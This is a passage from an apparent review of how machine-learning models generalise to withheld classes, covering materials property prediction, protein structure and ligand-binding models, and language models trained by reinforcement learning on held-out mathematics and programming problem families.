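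Differences in the type of split and the property predicted help to reconcile Li's results with Meredig's. K-means clusters materials by the distance between their inputs, so withholding a cluster removes a material's near neighbours from the training set. Withholding an element or a crystal symmetry often leaves those neighbours in the training set under another label. As for the properties, formation energy varies fairly regularly across the periodic table, while a high critical temperature in cuprates depends on something that most other superconductors lack. No study has run both kinds of split on both properties with the same models, so it is hard to say how much each difference matters.

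### When more data makes the error larger

Large neural networks usually improve steadily as their training sets grow. Li and colleagues found the same improvement on withheld groups that the training data covered well. On the difficult groups, extra data helped little or made the model worse.

With fluorine withheld, ALIGNN's already large error on fluorine compounds grew as the training set went from 100 materials to 100,000. With hydrogen withheld from the database of a million entries, the error on hydrogen compounds rose about fivefold as the training set grew from 10,000 to a million. The errors were spread narrowly around zero with the smaller training set, but the model increasingly overestimated the energies as data was added. Throughout, its error on ordinary test materials fell, so a developer who watched only the random-split score would have missed the problem.

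Longer training had a similar effect. For boosted trees with fluorine withheld, the error on fluorine compounds fell during the first 20 rounds and then rose steadily, while the error on ordinary materials kept falling. Li's team describes the hydrogen case as overfitting to the training domain, meaning the model increasingly fits a relationship that holds only without hydrogen. The root cause is still unknown.

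The team chose each model's settings for accuracy on random splits and used them in every test, so models tuned for unfamiliar chemistry might respond differently to more data. Hydrogen and fluorine are also extreme elements, so models may do less badly on most new families.

Witman and Schindler saw a milder version of this in their small dataset on removing atoms from crystals. Collecting more data greatly reduced the error on unseen compositions and crystal structures, but not on unseen elements, where the error sometimes rose slightly. They suspect that some of the new data added test elements that were even harder to predict.

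Large databases also contain fewer kinds of material than one might expect from their size. *Exploiting redundancy in large materials datasets for efficient machine learning* reports that, when tested on materials added later, models trained on a well-chosen 5 to 30% of older databases had only about 10% more error than models trained on all the data. Much of the remaining data was redundant, and adding more like it could hardly have taught a model about chemistry missing from the database.

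### Compounds of five or more elements

*Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) is a prominent test case in the dispute over coverage. The team trained graph networks called GNoME on successive rounds of computed crystals and used them to propose 2.2 million new structures that their calculations found more stable than known alternatives. The models also made accurate predictions for crystals with five or more different elements, although the training data contained no such crystals. The team presented this as emergent generalisation, an ability that appears as models and datasets grow.

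Li and colleagues dispute this. Their coverage measure put 92% of such compounds inside the training region. Errors on these compounds were even lower than on ordinary test materials, and they fell smoothly with more data, without the sudden improvement that "emergent" usually implies. *Efficient first principles based modeling via machine learning* (Li, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper involving some of the same researchers, had also found the ability in simple boosted trees, which are far smaller in scale than GNoME.

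There is also a physical reason to expect this. If a crystal's energy comes mostly from interactions between pairs of elements, a five-element compound involves ten pairs, and all ten can occur in two-element training compounds. The model then has to combine known interactions. GNoME could manage with plain indicators for the elements because every element in this test appeared in training.

Li's team has the better argument about the word "emergent" for the five-element compounds. The practical result still holds, because there are too many combinations of many elements to search by calculation, and a model that predicts them well is useful whether or not it is extrapolating. The argument about pairs also does not address a second example from Merchant's team, in which GNoME models trained on modified versions of known crystals made better predictions for randomly generated, high-energy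 structures as the training set grew. These structures differ in how their atoms are arranged, so counting elements doesn't show how well the training data covered them.

A test on gold alloys falls between the five-element case and a withheld element. *Learning Between the Lines (2026)* trained a model of the forces between atoms on 1,170 structures of pure gold and on gold-free alloys of 12 other metals, then tested it on 1,992 structures combining gold with one of the 12. The model had no data on how gold interacts with other metals, but it still predicted several of the alloys well. Errors were lower for alloys with copper and zinc, which have filled electron shells like gold's, but also for alloys with aluminium, which does not.

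### Is a covered class still new?

Li and colleagues conclude that most class holdouts in materials science measure interpolation. One objection is that the argument is partly circular. ALIGNN learns its representation in training, so if it places an unseen magnesium compound among similar compounds of other metals, it has already identified what the new compound resembles, which is a large part of generalising. Calling the prediction interpolation would then only redescribe the success, as it would for the network that received (sin x, cos x) instead of x.

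The objection has less force for the tests that withheld the fifth row of the periodic table. There the team measured coverage with fixed descriptors, so training had not moved the materials closer together, and 93% of the test materials were still covered. The materials were similar under these descriptors because chemists had chosen them beforehand to work across the periodic table.

Coverage matched accuracy for most materials. For some, a model placed the unfamiliar compound in a crowded part of the map where it did not belong and made a confident, badly wrong prediction. Coverage also corresponded to whether more data helped. The definition of coverage guarantees neither result, so they are the best evidence that the measure captures something real.

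The density measurement is fragile because a two-dimensional map must distort distances between materials described by hundreds of numbers. The density also depends on how spread out the map is, so a cut-off of 0.001 applies only to that map. The team also used the maps to explain scores it already had, which is easier than predicting which withheld groups a model will fail on.

The conclusion is therefore right in a limited sense. In most of these tests, a model interpolates within a representation where the new class already has neighbours. This is still generalisation, and often the useful kind. But it provides little evidence about a family whose important feature is missing from the representation, and a high score cannot show whether a future discovery will belong to such a family.

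### Can a model flag an unfamiliar material?

If coverage separates easy materials from hard ones, it might be used to warn a model's users about the hard ones. Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) tested this idea in *MOOD* (Dieng also worked on Li's study). They trained four kinds of graph network on five properties, withholding 15 groups such as nitrides or cubic crystals. They then used 15 detectors to score how unusual each material looked in the networks' internal representations. One detector used kernel density estimation, as Li's team had on its maps.

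The benchmark scores detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random withheld material as more unusual than a random ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5. Over 264 combinations of property, network and group, the best detector averaged 0.531 and kernel density averaged 0.518. The team also trained classifiers on the correct labels to check whether the representations contained the information needed to separate withheld from ordinary materials. These classifiers averaged only about 0.54, although in a few settings they separated the two almost perfectly.

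In most settings, even a classifier given the correct labels could not find the withheld group in the network's representation. This fits Li's argument that most named groups are not new to the model. Errors were also higher on the withheld group than on ordinary materials in only 153 of the 264 settings, although without a seen-class baseline, some of the other 111 may be groups that are easy to predict in any case. Where errors did rise, detectors based on distance and density did better the larger the rise.

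The detectors gave disappointing warnings of large errors. When a network declined to predict the materials that a detector rated most unusual, it avoided some of these errors, but achieved at most 37% of the improvement possible if the errors had been known in advance. Two of the detectors also performed close to chance on two of the properties when the team withheld computed clusters instead of named groups. A cluster that is distinct in the representation used to define it may not be distinct in the network's own representation.

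### Benchmarks built to be difficult

If many withheld groups are too easy, researchers can look for harder ones. *Benchmarking GNNs for OOD Materials Property Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) runs 12 graph networks on 1,375 tests built from six datasets. One of its methods clusters materials by the immediate surroundings of their atoms, which is close to the information that graph networks use. For most of the datasets, the team chose the number of clusters that gave the largest error.

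That produces difficult tests, but it introduces the opposite bias to the one Li's team criticised. Because the models' failures helped to define the test, the scores cannot be used to estimate performance on a typical new family. The average error over all 12 networks depended heavily on how the test materials were chosen. On superconductors, it was 2.6 under the mildest method and 76.4 under the harshest. For refractive index, it ranged from 0.22 to 1.57. The new clustering method was the harshest on five of the datasets but among the mildest on refractive index.

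Among the tests the team reports in detail, ALIGNN, from 2021, had the lowest error on three datasets, CrystalFramer, from 2025, on two, and another network on one. The models' uncertainty estimates often predicted their errors poorly. The rank correlation between the errors and the best uncertainty measure for each dataset ranged from 0.15 for superconductors to 0.61 for refractive index.

*Achieving Robust Extrapolation in Materials Property Prediction via Decoupled Transfer Learning (2026)* describes three ways to split the data. In the first, test materials belong to unseen structural groups but have ordinary property values. In the second, the groups are familiar but the values lie outside the training range. The third combines both. The withheld cuprates fit the third kind, because they are an unseen family and their critical temperatures are higher than those of the other superconductors.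 A low score on them could therefore come from the unfamiliar family, the higher temperatures, or both.

Predicting property values beyond the training range is hard even when the material's family is not new. *Known Unknowns (2025)* tested models on such values. For bulk modulus, which measures resistance to compression, the paper's method had an average error of 47 gigapascals on one collection, compared with 59 for CrabNet, a neural network that works from chemical formulas, and 74 for ridge regression.

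### Families that matter in use

Some recent tests withhold families that engineers would recognise. *Assessing data-driven predictions of band gap and electrical conductivity* (Ottomano, Goulermas and colleagues, 2024) covers transparent conductors, which let light through and carry current in touchscreens and solar cells. The team withheld one of ten known families at a time. Six of the ten are tin oxide with a small amount of another element added, and three are zinc oxide treated the same way. Withholding tin oxide with tantalum therefore leaves tin oxide with tungsten and four more relatives in training, much as withholding chloro Suzuki couplings leaves the bromo ones. The team found that the new candidates its models identified tended to resemble the conductors in the training data, though some were materials that researchers may have overlooked.

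For battery electrodes, *Machine Learning for Electrode Materials (2026)* compares leave-one-cluster-out cross-validation with folds that place members of every cluster in both the training and test sets. These folds are closer to a seen-class baseline than a plain random split, which can leave a cluster out of training.

*MOTIF (2026)* aims to improve predictions of the band gaps of layered perovskites, crystals in which organic molecules separate thin inorganic sheets, when a whole family of these molecules is withheld from training. The developers tried several ways of using a language model, and only having it propose groupings of the materials helped consistently. They kept a grouping only if it improved predictions on families they withheld from within the training data. This reduced the average error by 9%, from 0.122 to 0.111 electronvolts, compared with a baseline that combined boosted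 trees with a nearest-neighbour lookup.

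## Proteins tested on unseen folds and families

Materials researchers usually have to devise the groups they withhold, but protein researchers can use groups that biologists defined for other purposes. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Proteins in one family have similar sequences because they descend from a common ancestor. A superfamily contains families whose sequences have become very different but whose shapes and functions still suggest a common ancestor. A fold is the overall arrangement of a protein's helices (coiled stretches) and sheets (flat stretches made of side-by-side strands), together with the order in which the chain connects them. Unrelated proteins can have the same fold.

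CATH, a database dating from the 1990s, sorts protein domains (units that fold on their own) into nested levels. The broadest level, class, depends on how much helix and sheet a domain contains. Below it are architecture (how the helices and sheets are arranged in space), topology (roughly the fold) and homologous superfamily. These levels are based on geometry and evolutionary descent, not on any model's representation, so a withheld CATH group may still have close neighbours in that representation, as most withheld groups of materials did.

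### A structure predictor trained without whole folds

AlphaFold2 predicts a protein's structure from its sequence, but DeepMind did not release its training code. Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024), in *OpenFold*, rebuilt the model, trained it from scratch and matched its accuracy. They then retrained it repeatedly with parts of CATH missing. A full training run takes about 50,000 hours of processor time, but the model reaches about 90% of its final accuracy in 3% of that, so they stopped these runs early. They also switched off templates, the known structures of related proteins that AlphaFold2 can take as extra input, because templates could have exposed the model to the withheld folds.

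The score was lDDT, which compares distances between nearby amino acids in the predicted and true structures. For each pair, it checks whether the predicted distance is within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms of the true one (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). If the true distance is 8 ångströms and the model predicts 9.5, the pair passes two of the four checks and scores 0.5. lDDT is the average over all pairs, and ranges from 0 to 1.

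The team withheld groups at three levels:

- **Topology:** They removed 100 of CATH's 1,385 topologies and tested on one protein from each.
- **Architecture:** They tested on 100 proteins from five withheld architectures, out of 42.
- **Class:** They trained one model only on mainly helical proteins and another only on mainly sheet proteins, then tested both on domains containing plenty of each.

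For topologies and architectures, the researchers also trained models on shrinking shares of the remaining groups. Even models trained on the smallest sets, with 5% of the topologies or a single architecture, scored near 0.6 on the withheld groups. The first AlphaFold, trained on more than 100,000 protein chains, had a median score of 0.62 at the 2018 prediction contest it won, though on different proteins. The models trained on one CATH class scored above 0.7.

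These runs had no baseline on seen classes, and each level had its own test proteins. To compare the levels, Ahdritz and colleagues rescored every model on nearly 200 recent structures from CAMEO, a service that continuously tests structure predictors. CAMEO includes proteins of all kinds, so these scores measure the effect of a narrower training set on overall accuracy, not accuracy on the withheld groups alone.

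| Share of remaining groups used for training | 100% | 50% | 10% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topologies | 0.806 | 0.786 | 0.678 | 0.567 |
| Architectures | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.627 | 0.586 |

The model trained on mainly helical proteins scored 0.689 on this set, and the one trained on mainly sheet proteins scored 0.713. A model trained on 10,000 chains chosen at random scored above 0.81.

The variety of the training chains mattered as well as their number. Training on about 6,400 chains from 10% of the topologies gave a worse model than training on 5,000 random chains. Baxter's theorem, which counts tasks separately from examples, would lead us to expect this.

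### Why the scores held up

Ahdritz and colleagues think the model learns mostly from local patterns, such as short fragments and single helices, and much less from whole folds. A new fold is largely a new arrangement of familiar pieces. The order in which the model learned supports this. After 1,000 training steps, its predictions scored above 50 out of 100 on a measure of structural accuracy for ten-amino-acid fragments but below 10 for whole proteins, which improved later.

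The class test is harder to explain this way, because it removed most examples of one kind of piece. Some remained, since mainly helical proteins contain some sheet and mainly sheet proteins some helix. The models also made the errors one would expect from their training. The helix-trained model failed to form proper sheets in a sheet-rich human protein and put a small helix where none belonged. The sheet-trained model predicted poorly aligned helices in a helical protein from rice. In both cases the overall shape was roughly right, which counts toward the lDDT score.

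AlphaFold2's input also includes an alignment, in which the sequences of a protein's relatives from many species are stacked so that corresponding positions line up. If two positions touch in the folded protein, changes at one tend to accompany changes at the other. For instance, if position 80 carries a negative charge whenever position 12 carries a positive one, the two are probably close together. Biologists used this signal, called coevolution, to predict structures before AlphaFold2, in some cases with no known structures to train on.

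Each protein from a withheld fold therefore came with an alignment that held evidence about its shape. This isn't leakage, because a biologist studying a new natural protein can usually collect the same kind of alignment, but it does limit the conclusion. Ahdritz and colleagues note that the model learns how alignments relate to structures, and that nobody has shown the design works on problems without a coevolutionary signal.

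### Binding strength in unseen families

A drug usually works by attaching to a protein in a hollow called a binding pocket. Chemists call the attached molecule a ligand and the strength of its binding the affinity. They measure affinity on a logarithmic scale, pK, where each extra unit means ten times tighter binding.

Papers on affinity models usually report the correlation between predicted and measured pK over many proteins at once, and a model can score well while ignoring the ligand. Suppose three ligands of family A have pK values of 4, 5 and 6, and three ligands of family B have 7, 8 and 9. A model that always predicts the family's average, 5 or 8, has a correlation of 0.88 over all six ligands, but it can't rank the ligands within either family.

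Yazdani-Jahromi, Padhi and Garibay (2026), in *MIRAGE*, found the same effect in 18,759 real protein–ligand complexes. They trained a random forest that received only the protein. Its correlation was about 0.64 under a random split and 0.25 to 0.33 when they withheld families. Much of its random-split performance therefore came from recognizing the protein's family.

*Generalization Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) withheld seven clusters of similar pockets, each containing 207 to 2,714 complexes. GEMS, a graph network, had a correlation of 0.815 on the field's standard benchmark, even after near-duplicates were removed from its training data. On the withheld clusters, its correlation averaged 0.470 and ranged from 0.236 to 0.717. A little extra training on 25 complexes from each cluster raised the average on the remaining complexes to 0.537.

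If that second figure is a rough seen-class baseline, the extrapolation gap is only about 0.07, far less than the drop from 0.815. Twenty-five complexes may be too few to teach a model about a cluster. The benchmark is probably also easier, because it mixes many families, so the kind of prediction in the six-ligand example scores well on it. The effect of the extra complexes also varied by cluster, with the correlation rising from 0.236 to 0.620 on one and falling from 0.609 to 0.563 on the largest.

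The newest models, which predict affinity along with the structure of the whole complex, are often impractical to retrain. Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues instead sorted their test complexes by how many structures from the same family were public by 2019. For one such model, Nesso-1, the correlation between predicted and measured affinity was 0.45 higher in families with more than 300 structures than in families with one. A random forest trained without the test family, using simple descriptions of the ligand and the protein, showed no such rise. In families with at most five structures, the forest's correlation was 0.41, compared with 0.32 for Nesso-1. The forest also scored higher than Boltz-2, another model of this kind, but that comparison used only 189 complexes, too few to be conclusive.

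This is not a class holdout, because nobody outside the developers can reconstruct exactly what the models trained on. The team describes family size as a proxy and accepts that small families may be harder for other reasons. But the forest's scores are flat across family sizes, so difficulty alone is an unlikely explanation.

Benjamin Brown, a pharmacologist, tested models on entire protein superfamilies after leaving those superfamilies and all their associated chemical data out of training. According to Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt scientist tackles key roadblock for AI in drug discovery* (2025), models that did well on standard benchmarks could do significantly worse on the withheld superfamilies. Brown's own model, CORDIAL, receives only the distances and physical properties of pairs of interacting atoms, not the full structures of protein and drug, so it has less information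 with which to recognise a protein family and use that as a shortcut. Its failures were more predictable, but its gains over conventional scoring methods were modest.

Conventional methods also performed well in *CATH-ddG*, which covers the related task of predicting how a mutation changes the binding between two proteins. On withheld CATH superfamilies, the new model reached a correlation of 0.615, against 0.459 for the best earlier learned model. The physics-based program flex ddG still beat most of the learned models, though it is about 100,000 times slower.

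Small changes in how similar test proteins can be to training proteins can affect a model's score. *A Large-Scale Dataset and Benchmark* (2026) tested models that predict whether a protein and a molecule bind. One of them, FusionDTI, had an AUROC (the ranking score used for the materials detectors) of 0.818 when test proteins could share at most 25% similarity with training proteins and 0.918 when the limit was 33%. Limiting the similarity of the molecules had a smaller effect.

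### Where the ligand sits

Co-folding models such as AlphaFold3 predict a protein's structure and its ligand's position, or pose, together. In *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) tested four of these models on 2,600 complexes released after the models' training cutoff. They counted a prediction as successful if the ligand's atoms were within 2 ångströms of their true positions on average and the distances between ligand and protein were also accurate.

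For each test complex, the team searched the training data for the most similar complex. The similarity score multiplies the share of the pocket that two complexes have in common by the overlap between their ligands' poses. A training complex that matches 90% of the pocket but only half of the pose scores 45 out of 100. All four models succeeded more often as similarity rose. A time split alone would have hidden much of this effect, because 75% of the ligands in the newer complexes scored above 50.

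The unfamiliar complexes were not harder in themselves, since a conventional docking program given the correct protein shape and pocket did about equally well at every level of similarity. The researchers also tested a counterpart to Meredig's lookup table, which copied the ligand's pose from the most similar training complex. It did nearly as well as AlphaFold3 on the most familiar complexes.

Boltz-2 trained on over 25,000 more database entries than its predecessor, Boltz-1. The added entries put more test complexes near the training data, but performance on complexes unlike the training data did not visibly improve.

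Newer models show a similar difference between benchmarks. Jang, Kim and Ahn (2026), in *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations*, give success rates of 61 to 64% for AlphaFold3, Protenix and ESMFold2 on a general benchmark, and 21 to 29% on the low-similarity part of Škrinjar's benchmark. The two benchmarks contain different complexes, so the difference is not an extrapolation gap. For peptides, *Molecular docking versus co-folding for protein–peptide pose prediction* reports that Boltz-2 led on a collection that overlapped with its training set, but fell slightly below two older models without the overlap.

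The evidence that co-folding models rely on memorisation is not conclusive. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* tested three of these models on a coronavirus protein, using ligands unlike those in training. The models put 90 to 92% of the ligands in the right part of the pocket, compared with 80% for a docking program, and each predicted more than half of the poses to within 2 ångströms. Because all the ligands bind to one protein, the test covers new molecules but not new protein families.

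### Evidence that comes with the test case

Withholding folds reduced a structure predictor's performance less than unfamiliar complexes reduced a binding model's, and one reason seems to be the evidence each model receives with the test case. Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues tested this by running the same Boltz-2 weights with and without alignments on 50 proteins from single-structure families and 50 from families with many structures. Without alignments, the model placed the ligand correctly for 2% of the first group and 66% of the second. With alignments, the success rate rose to 46% for the first group and stayed at 66% for the second. Alignments corrected the placement for 22 of the 50 proteins in the first group and made no correct placement wrong.

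Part of the remaining 20-point difference may arise because the unfamiliar group is harder to predict in general. The conventional docking program smina, which started from the correct protein shape, succeeded on 62% of the unfamiliar group and 86% of the familiar one. Its 24-point difference is not directly comparable with Boltz-2's, because Boltz-2 also had to predict the protein's shape.

Structure prediction also has trouble when the alignment is a poor guide, as it can be for proteins that switch between two folds. Bryant and Noé retrained AlphaFold2's network on data that excluded proteins' alternative shapes, and called the result CFold. According to *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction*, CFold predicted 57% of the withheld shapes correctly, mostly those that differed modestly from the known one. It systematically failed on fold switchers,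 probably because the alignment and the training data both point towards the protein's more familiar fold. In *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations*, Schafer and Porter (2025) used CFold to check whether AlphaFold2's successes on such proteins came from having trained on both folds.

Škrinjar and colleagues suggest that co-folding models need physics or some other outside source of information about binding. They contrast the problem with AlphaFold2's, which could draw on alignments of related proteins. No database holds millions of natural relatives of a synthetic molecule, each with matching changes in the pocket it binds.

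Škrinjar's team found that most successes on the unfamiliar complexes involved ligands with more than 100 close analogues in the training data, such as the helper molecules that many enzymes use and relatives of amino acids and nucleotides. These ligands appear in many proteins, much as the same helix appears in many folds. A drug-like molecule typically has recorded structures in only a few pockets, so a model has little chance to learn how it binds elsewhere.

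## Mathematical problem families left out of training

Chemists and biologists who withhold a class work with examples that other people recorded for other reasons. They often can't tell what a model needs to know to get an example right, and relatives of the withheld class may stay in training under another name, as the Stille and Negishi couplings did when Bradshaw and colleagues removed the Suzuki reactions. Generated mathematics problems give an experimenter more control. Someone writes a template, such as "What is the greatest common divisor of a and b?", and a program fills in the numbers and computes the answer. The experimenter knows which method solves each problem, can raise the difficulty gradually, and has a complete list of the problems used in training. Each problem has a single right answer, so nobody has to decide whether an unexpected answer is acceptable.

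Experimenters usually withhold a problem family only from the last stage of training. They start from a language model that has already trained on an enormous collection of text, which contains a great deal of mathematics and sometimes the test problems themselves. The model may well have read about the withheld family, even though it gets no practice on it in the last stage.

### OMEGA's three tests

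*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses 40 problem templates in six areas: arithmetic, algebra, combinatorics, number theory, geometry, and logic and puzzles. Each template has its own scale of complexity, such as the number of digits for greatest common divisors. Programs rather than people work out the answers by solving equations, listing all the cases or, for some geometry problems, counting the shapes in a drawing.

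The team adapted its three tests from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's account of creativity:

- In an exploratory test, the model trains on easy problems from a template and faces harder ones from the same template.
- In a compositional test, it trains on two skills separately and faces problems that need both.
- In a transformative test, it trains on problems that yield to a standard method and faces similar-looking ones for which that method fails or becomes very laborious.

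The exploratory test keeps easier problems from the same family in training, so it is not quite a class holdout. The other two tests leave out a whole kind of problem.

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning. In this method, the model writes many attempts at each problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the kinds of attempt that succeeded more likely. Each run used about 1,000 problems and took about 12 hours on 32 graphics processors. The team compared the model's scores before and after training. A model of the same size that specialised in mathematics gave similar results.

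### Harder problems of a familiar kind

One family consists of logic puzzles. In one example, Eric and Arnold live in two houses, numbered 1 and 2. One was born in April and the other in September, and their mothers are Aniya and Holly. The clues are that Eric lives to the left of Holly's child and that the person born in April lives in house 1. So Eric lives in house 1 and was born in April, and Arnold is Holly's child. The model trained on puzzles with up to three people or attributes, and the harder test puzzles had four.

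The model started at about 30% on these puzzles. Training raised its score by 61 percentage points on new puzzles of the size it had trained on and by 53 points on larger ones, so most of the gain carried over. In geometry, where it started below 15%, it gained 31 points on familiar problems and 8 on harder ones. Across all families, the mathematics model gained an average of 51 points on familiar problems and 24 on harder ones.

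Training barely improved accuracy on some families. Training on greatest common divisors of numbers with up to 12 digits raised accuracy on numbers with 15 to 20 digits from 6% to 10%. The team then trained on a wider range of sizes and tested on numbers of 25 digits or more, where accuracy stayed at 3%. That failure may have little to do with reasoning, because the usual method is a long chain of divisions and a single wrong digit makes the answer wrong.

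Leading models of the time, including DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, showed the same decline without any extra training. They scored close to 100% on the easiest problems and fell towards zero as complexity grew. On the hardest problems about distributing letters among boxes, 32 attempts per problem produced no correct answer. A short program solved one of these problems in steps that would take roughly 21,000 tokens (word fragments) to write out, well within the models' limits. At the lowest level of complexity, about 38% of the wrong responses had contained the right answer before the model switched to a wrong one. AI systems have since solved open research problems in mathematics, so these scores describe the models of early 2025.

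### Two trained skills in one problem

In one compositional test, the model was trained to find the greatest common divisor of two integers and, separately, the roots of polynomials. It then had to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials, x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. They factor as (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and (x² + 1)(x² − 4), so the answer is x² + 1.

Training improved accuracy on the separate skills, often to more than 69%. It didn't improve accuracy on the polynomial divisors, and it added about 6 points or less on most of the other combinations. Sun's team suspects that the model overfits to the patterns of each skill and doesn't learn strategies it can recombine.

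The polynomial problem may also need more than the two practised skills. The shared factor x² + 1 has no real roots. A model that listed the real roots of both polynomials, as it had practised, would get 1 for one and 2 and −2 for the other, and would find no common factor. To succeed, it has to keep the part left over after dividing out the roots, or apply the integer method to polynomials.

The team also checked whether the choice of training skills mattered. One test is to count the rectangles that the sides and diagonals of a regular 12-sided polygon form. The original training skills were counting the pieces that a rotated polygon's diagonals make and counting patterns in strings of letters. The team then replaced one or both.

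| Skills practised | Accuracy on the combined problem |
|---|---|
| Before any practice | 5% |
| Greatest common divisors and linear equations | 2% |
| Basic geometry and letter patterns | 7% |
| Rotated polygons and distributing letters | 10% |
| Rotated polygons and letter patterns | 20% |

One would expect this order if the model were combining the skills, and a second combination gave a broadly similar ranking. But the compositional test sets had only 20 to 50 problems, so the best result in the table amounts to between three and eight extra correct answers.

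### Problems that defeat the practised method

A family of word-counting problems shows what the team means by a transformative problem. In training, the model might count the five-letter words it can form from three c's, two a's and two t's. The practised method is to add up the cases. There are 40 words with three c's, 60 with two and 30 with one, for a total of 130. In the test, the words have n letters, and there are n − 1 copies of each of three letters. Going through cases is impractical for a general n, and it is easier to subtract the words that the limited supply rules out. An unlimited supply would give 3ⁿ words, and the limit excludes only the three that repeat one letter n times, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3.

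Training raised scores on the familiar versions, for example by 56 points on matrix rank. Accuracy on the transformative versions stayed low, often at 0%. The one notable gain, 10 points on a geometry problem about circles, came from simple variants that the old method could still solve.

Matrix rank was the exception where the model's score fell after training. The rank of a grid of numbers is the number of nonzero rows left after subtracting multiples of rows from one another until every redundant row is zero. The model trained on small grids of arbitrary integers. The test grid had n rows and n columns, with a 1 wherever the row and column numbers add up to an even number and a 0 everywhere else. Its rows alternate between two patterns, so the rank is 2 for any n above 1. The model scored 70% on this test before training and 40% afterwards. The team attributes the drop to a brittle habit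 entrenched by reinforcement learning.

### One small model and a dozen hours

OMEGA has no seen-class baseline, so a score of 0% on the transformative problems could mean either that the model needed examples of the new method or that a 7-billion-parameter model couldn't carry it out even with examples.

The transformative tests were also designed to make a model fail if it sticks to the methods it practised, so they have the same bias as the materials benchmarks designed to find the largest error. The label "transformative" is doubtful where a practised method still works. For example, the practised row subtraction gives the right answer in two steps for a 4-by-4 version of the alternating grid.

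The labels describe how a test problem relates to the training set, so the same problem can change label when the training set changes. For example, counting rectangles in a 12-sided polygon is the team's example of an exploratory test after practice on an 8-sided one, but it is also the compositional test in the table above. Whether a problem counts as needing a new strategy depends on what the experimenter chose to teach, and nobody can list everything the model learned in pretraining.

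Even so, the model usually failed to combine two skills it had learned well. But this result comes from small models, short runs and a few dozen questions per test, and later experiments have distinguished between several possible reasons for the failure.

### Learning a method the model could not find

Some of the same researchers ran a follow-up on programming problems. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) used Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build machines that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a text language for describing the machines, so it could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. In one family of problems, the machine must accept tapes that contain a given colour pattern. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, solved none of these problems in 128 attempts at each.

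Ordinary reinforcement learning failed here because every attempt earned a reward of zero, so training could not favor better attempts over worse ones. The team therefore began by giving partial credit for the share of test cases that a machine handled correctly, and later switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 further training steps, the model solved fewer than 1% of the problems. Then its score jumped to nearly 100% on test problems from the same family. Machine learning researchers call such a delayed jump grokking.

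This result answers a question that OMEGA left open, though on different problems. The model trained on 742 examples of the family, so its 100% score is a baseline for a seen class, not a result on a withheld one. The result shows that a small model can learn a method it showed no sign of having, and that a run stopped after a few hundred steps could have missed this. On a harder Manufactoria family, the same partial credit never led to a complete solution.

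The team also tested whether training on one family could prepare the model for another. It trained each copy of the model on basic problems and then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty. One required matching colour patterns, and the other required reading the tape as a binary number, with blue as 1 and red as 0, and comparing it with a threshold. Only the copy trained on pattern matching went on to master the target family, which is also about patterns, so similar difficulty was not enough without a similar method.

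A set of simulation problems came closest to repeating OMEGA's three tests. The model had to write a program that computes a bouncing ball's position at a given time. It trained separately on six variations, such as a rotating container, a moving container or added gravity, with 1,000 easy problems for each.

| Test | Complete solutions after training |
|---|---|
| Easy problems of the practised kinds | 70–85% |
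| Somewhat harder problems | 50–75% |
| Medium problems | 15–50% |
| Hard problems | below 10% |
| Two practised variations combined | 60–70% |
| Special motions, such as perfectly periodic bouncing | near 0% |

Scores on the combination tests rose from near zero to well over half, unlike in OMEGA. The team attributes this to the structure of programs, since code for gravity and code for a moving container can sit side by side in one simulation. Finding a polynomial divisor, by contrast, requires merging the two ideas into a single argument. Scores on the transformative tests stayed near zero here too, which makes it less likely that OMEGA's result came from its particular problems or from reinforcement learning that was too brief to teach the practised skills.

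### Practising skills apart or together

Under some conditions, reinforcement learning can teach models to combine skills they already have. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) used invented functions that transform strings of characters. When a model already knew f and g, reinforcement learning taught it to apply one after the other in combinations it had not seen. The ability extended to chains of more than two functions and carried over to a different task. Ordinary next-word training on the same data had none of these effects.

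*Select and Improve* (2026) reports less encouraging results for chains of calculations in which each answer feeds the next. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts helped greatly if the model's earlier training had included some worked examples with two parts. Without those examples it gave no improvement, even though the model could do every part separately. The paper acknowledges that this conflicts with Yuan's result. A third experiment, *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, suggests that the difference comes from the training before reinforcement learning. It controlled pretraining as well, so there was no doubt about what the model had already read. Reinforcement learning built new multi-step procedures only when pretraining had organised the basic steps into procedures, not when the model had merely seen the steps.

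*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) directly compares training on single-step tasks with training on multi-step tasks. The tasks are operations on stored data. A single-step task starts with the list [1, 2, 3] and asks for the result of inserting 4 at position 2, counting from 0, which is [1, 2, 4, 3]. A multi-step task goes on to delete position 0 and insert 5 at position 1, ending with [2, 5, 4, 3]. One copy of the model was trained only on single-step tasks and another only on multi-step tasks, for the same number of training steps. The first copy got better at single-step tasks but gained little or nothing on multi-step tasks. The second improved on multi-step tasks and generally matched the first on single-step tasks. Two models from other families showed the same pattern when a task mixed insertions with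 deletions.

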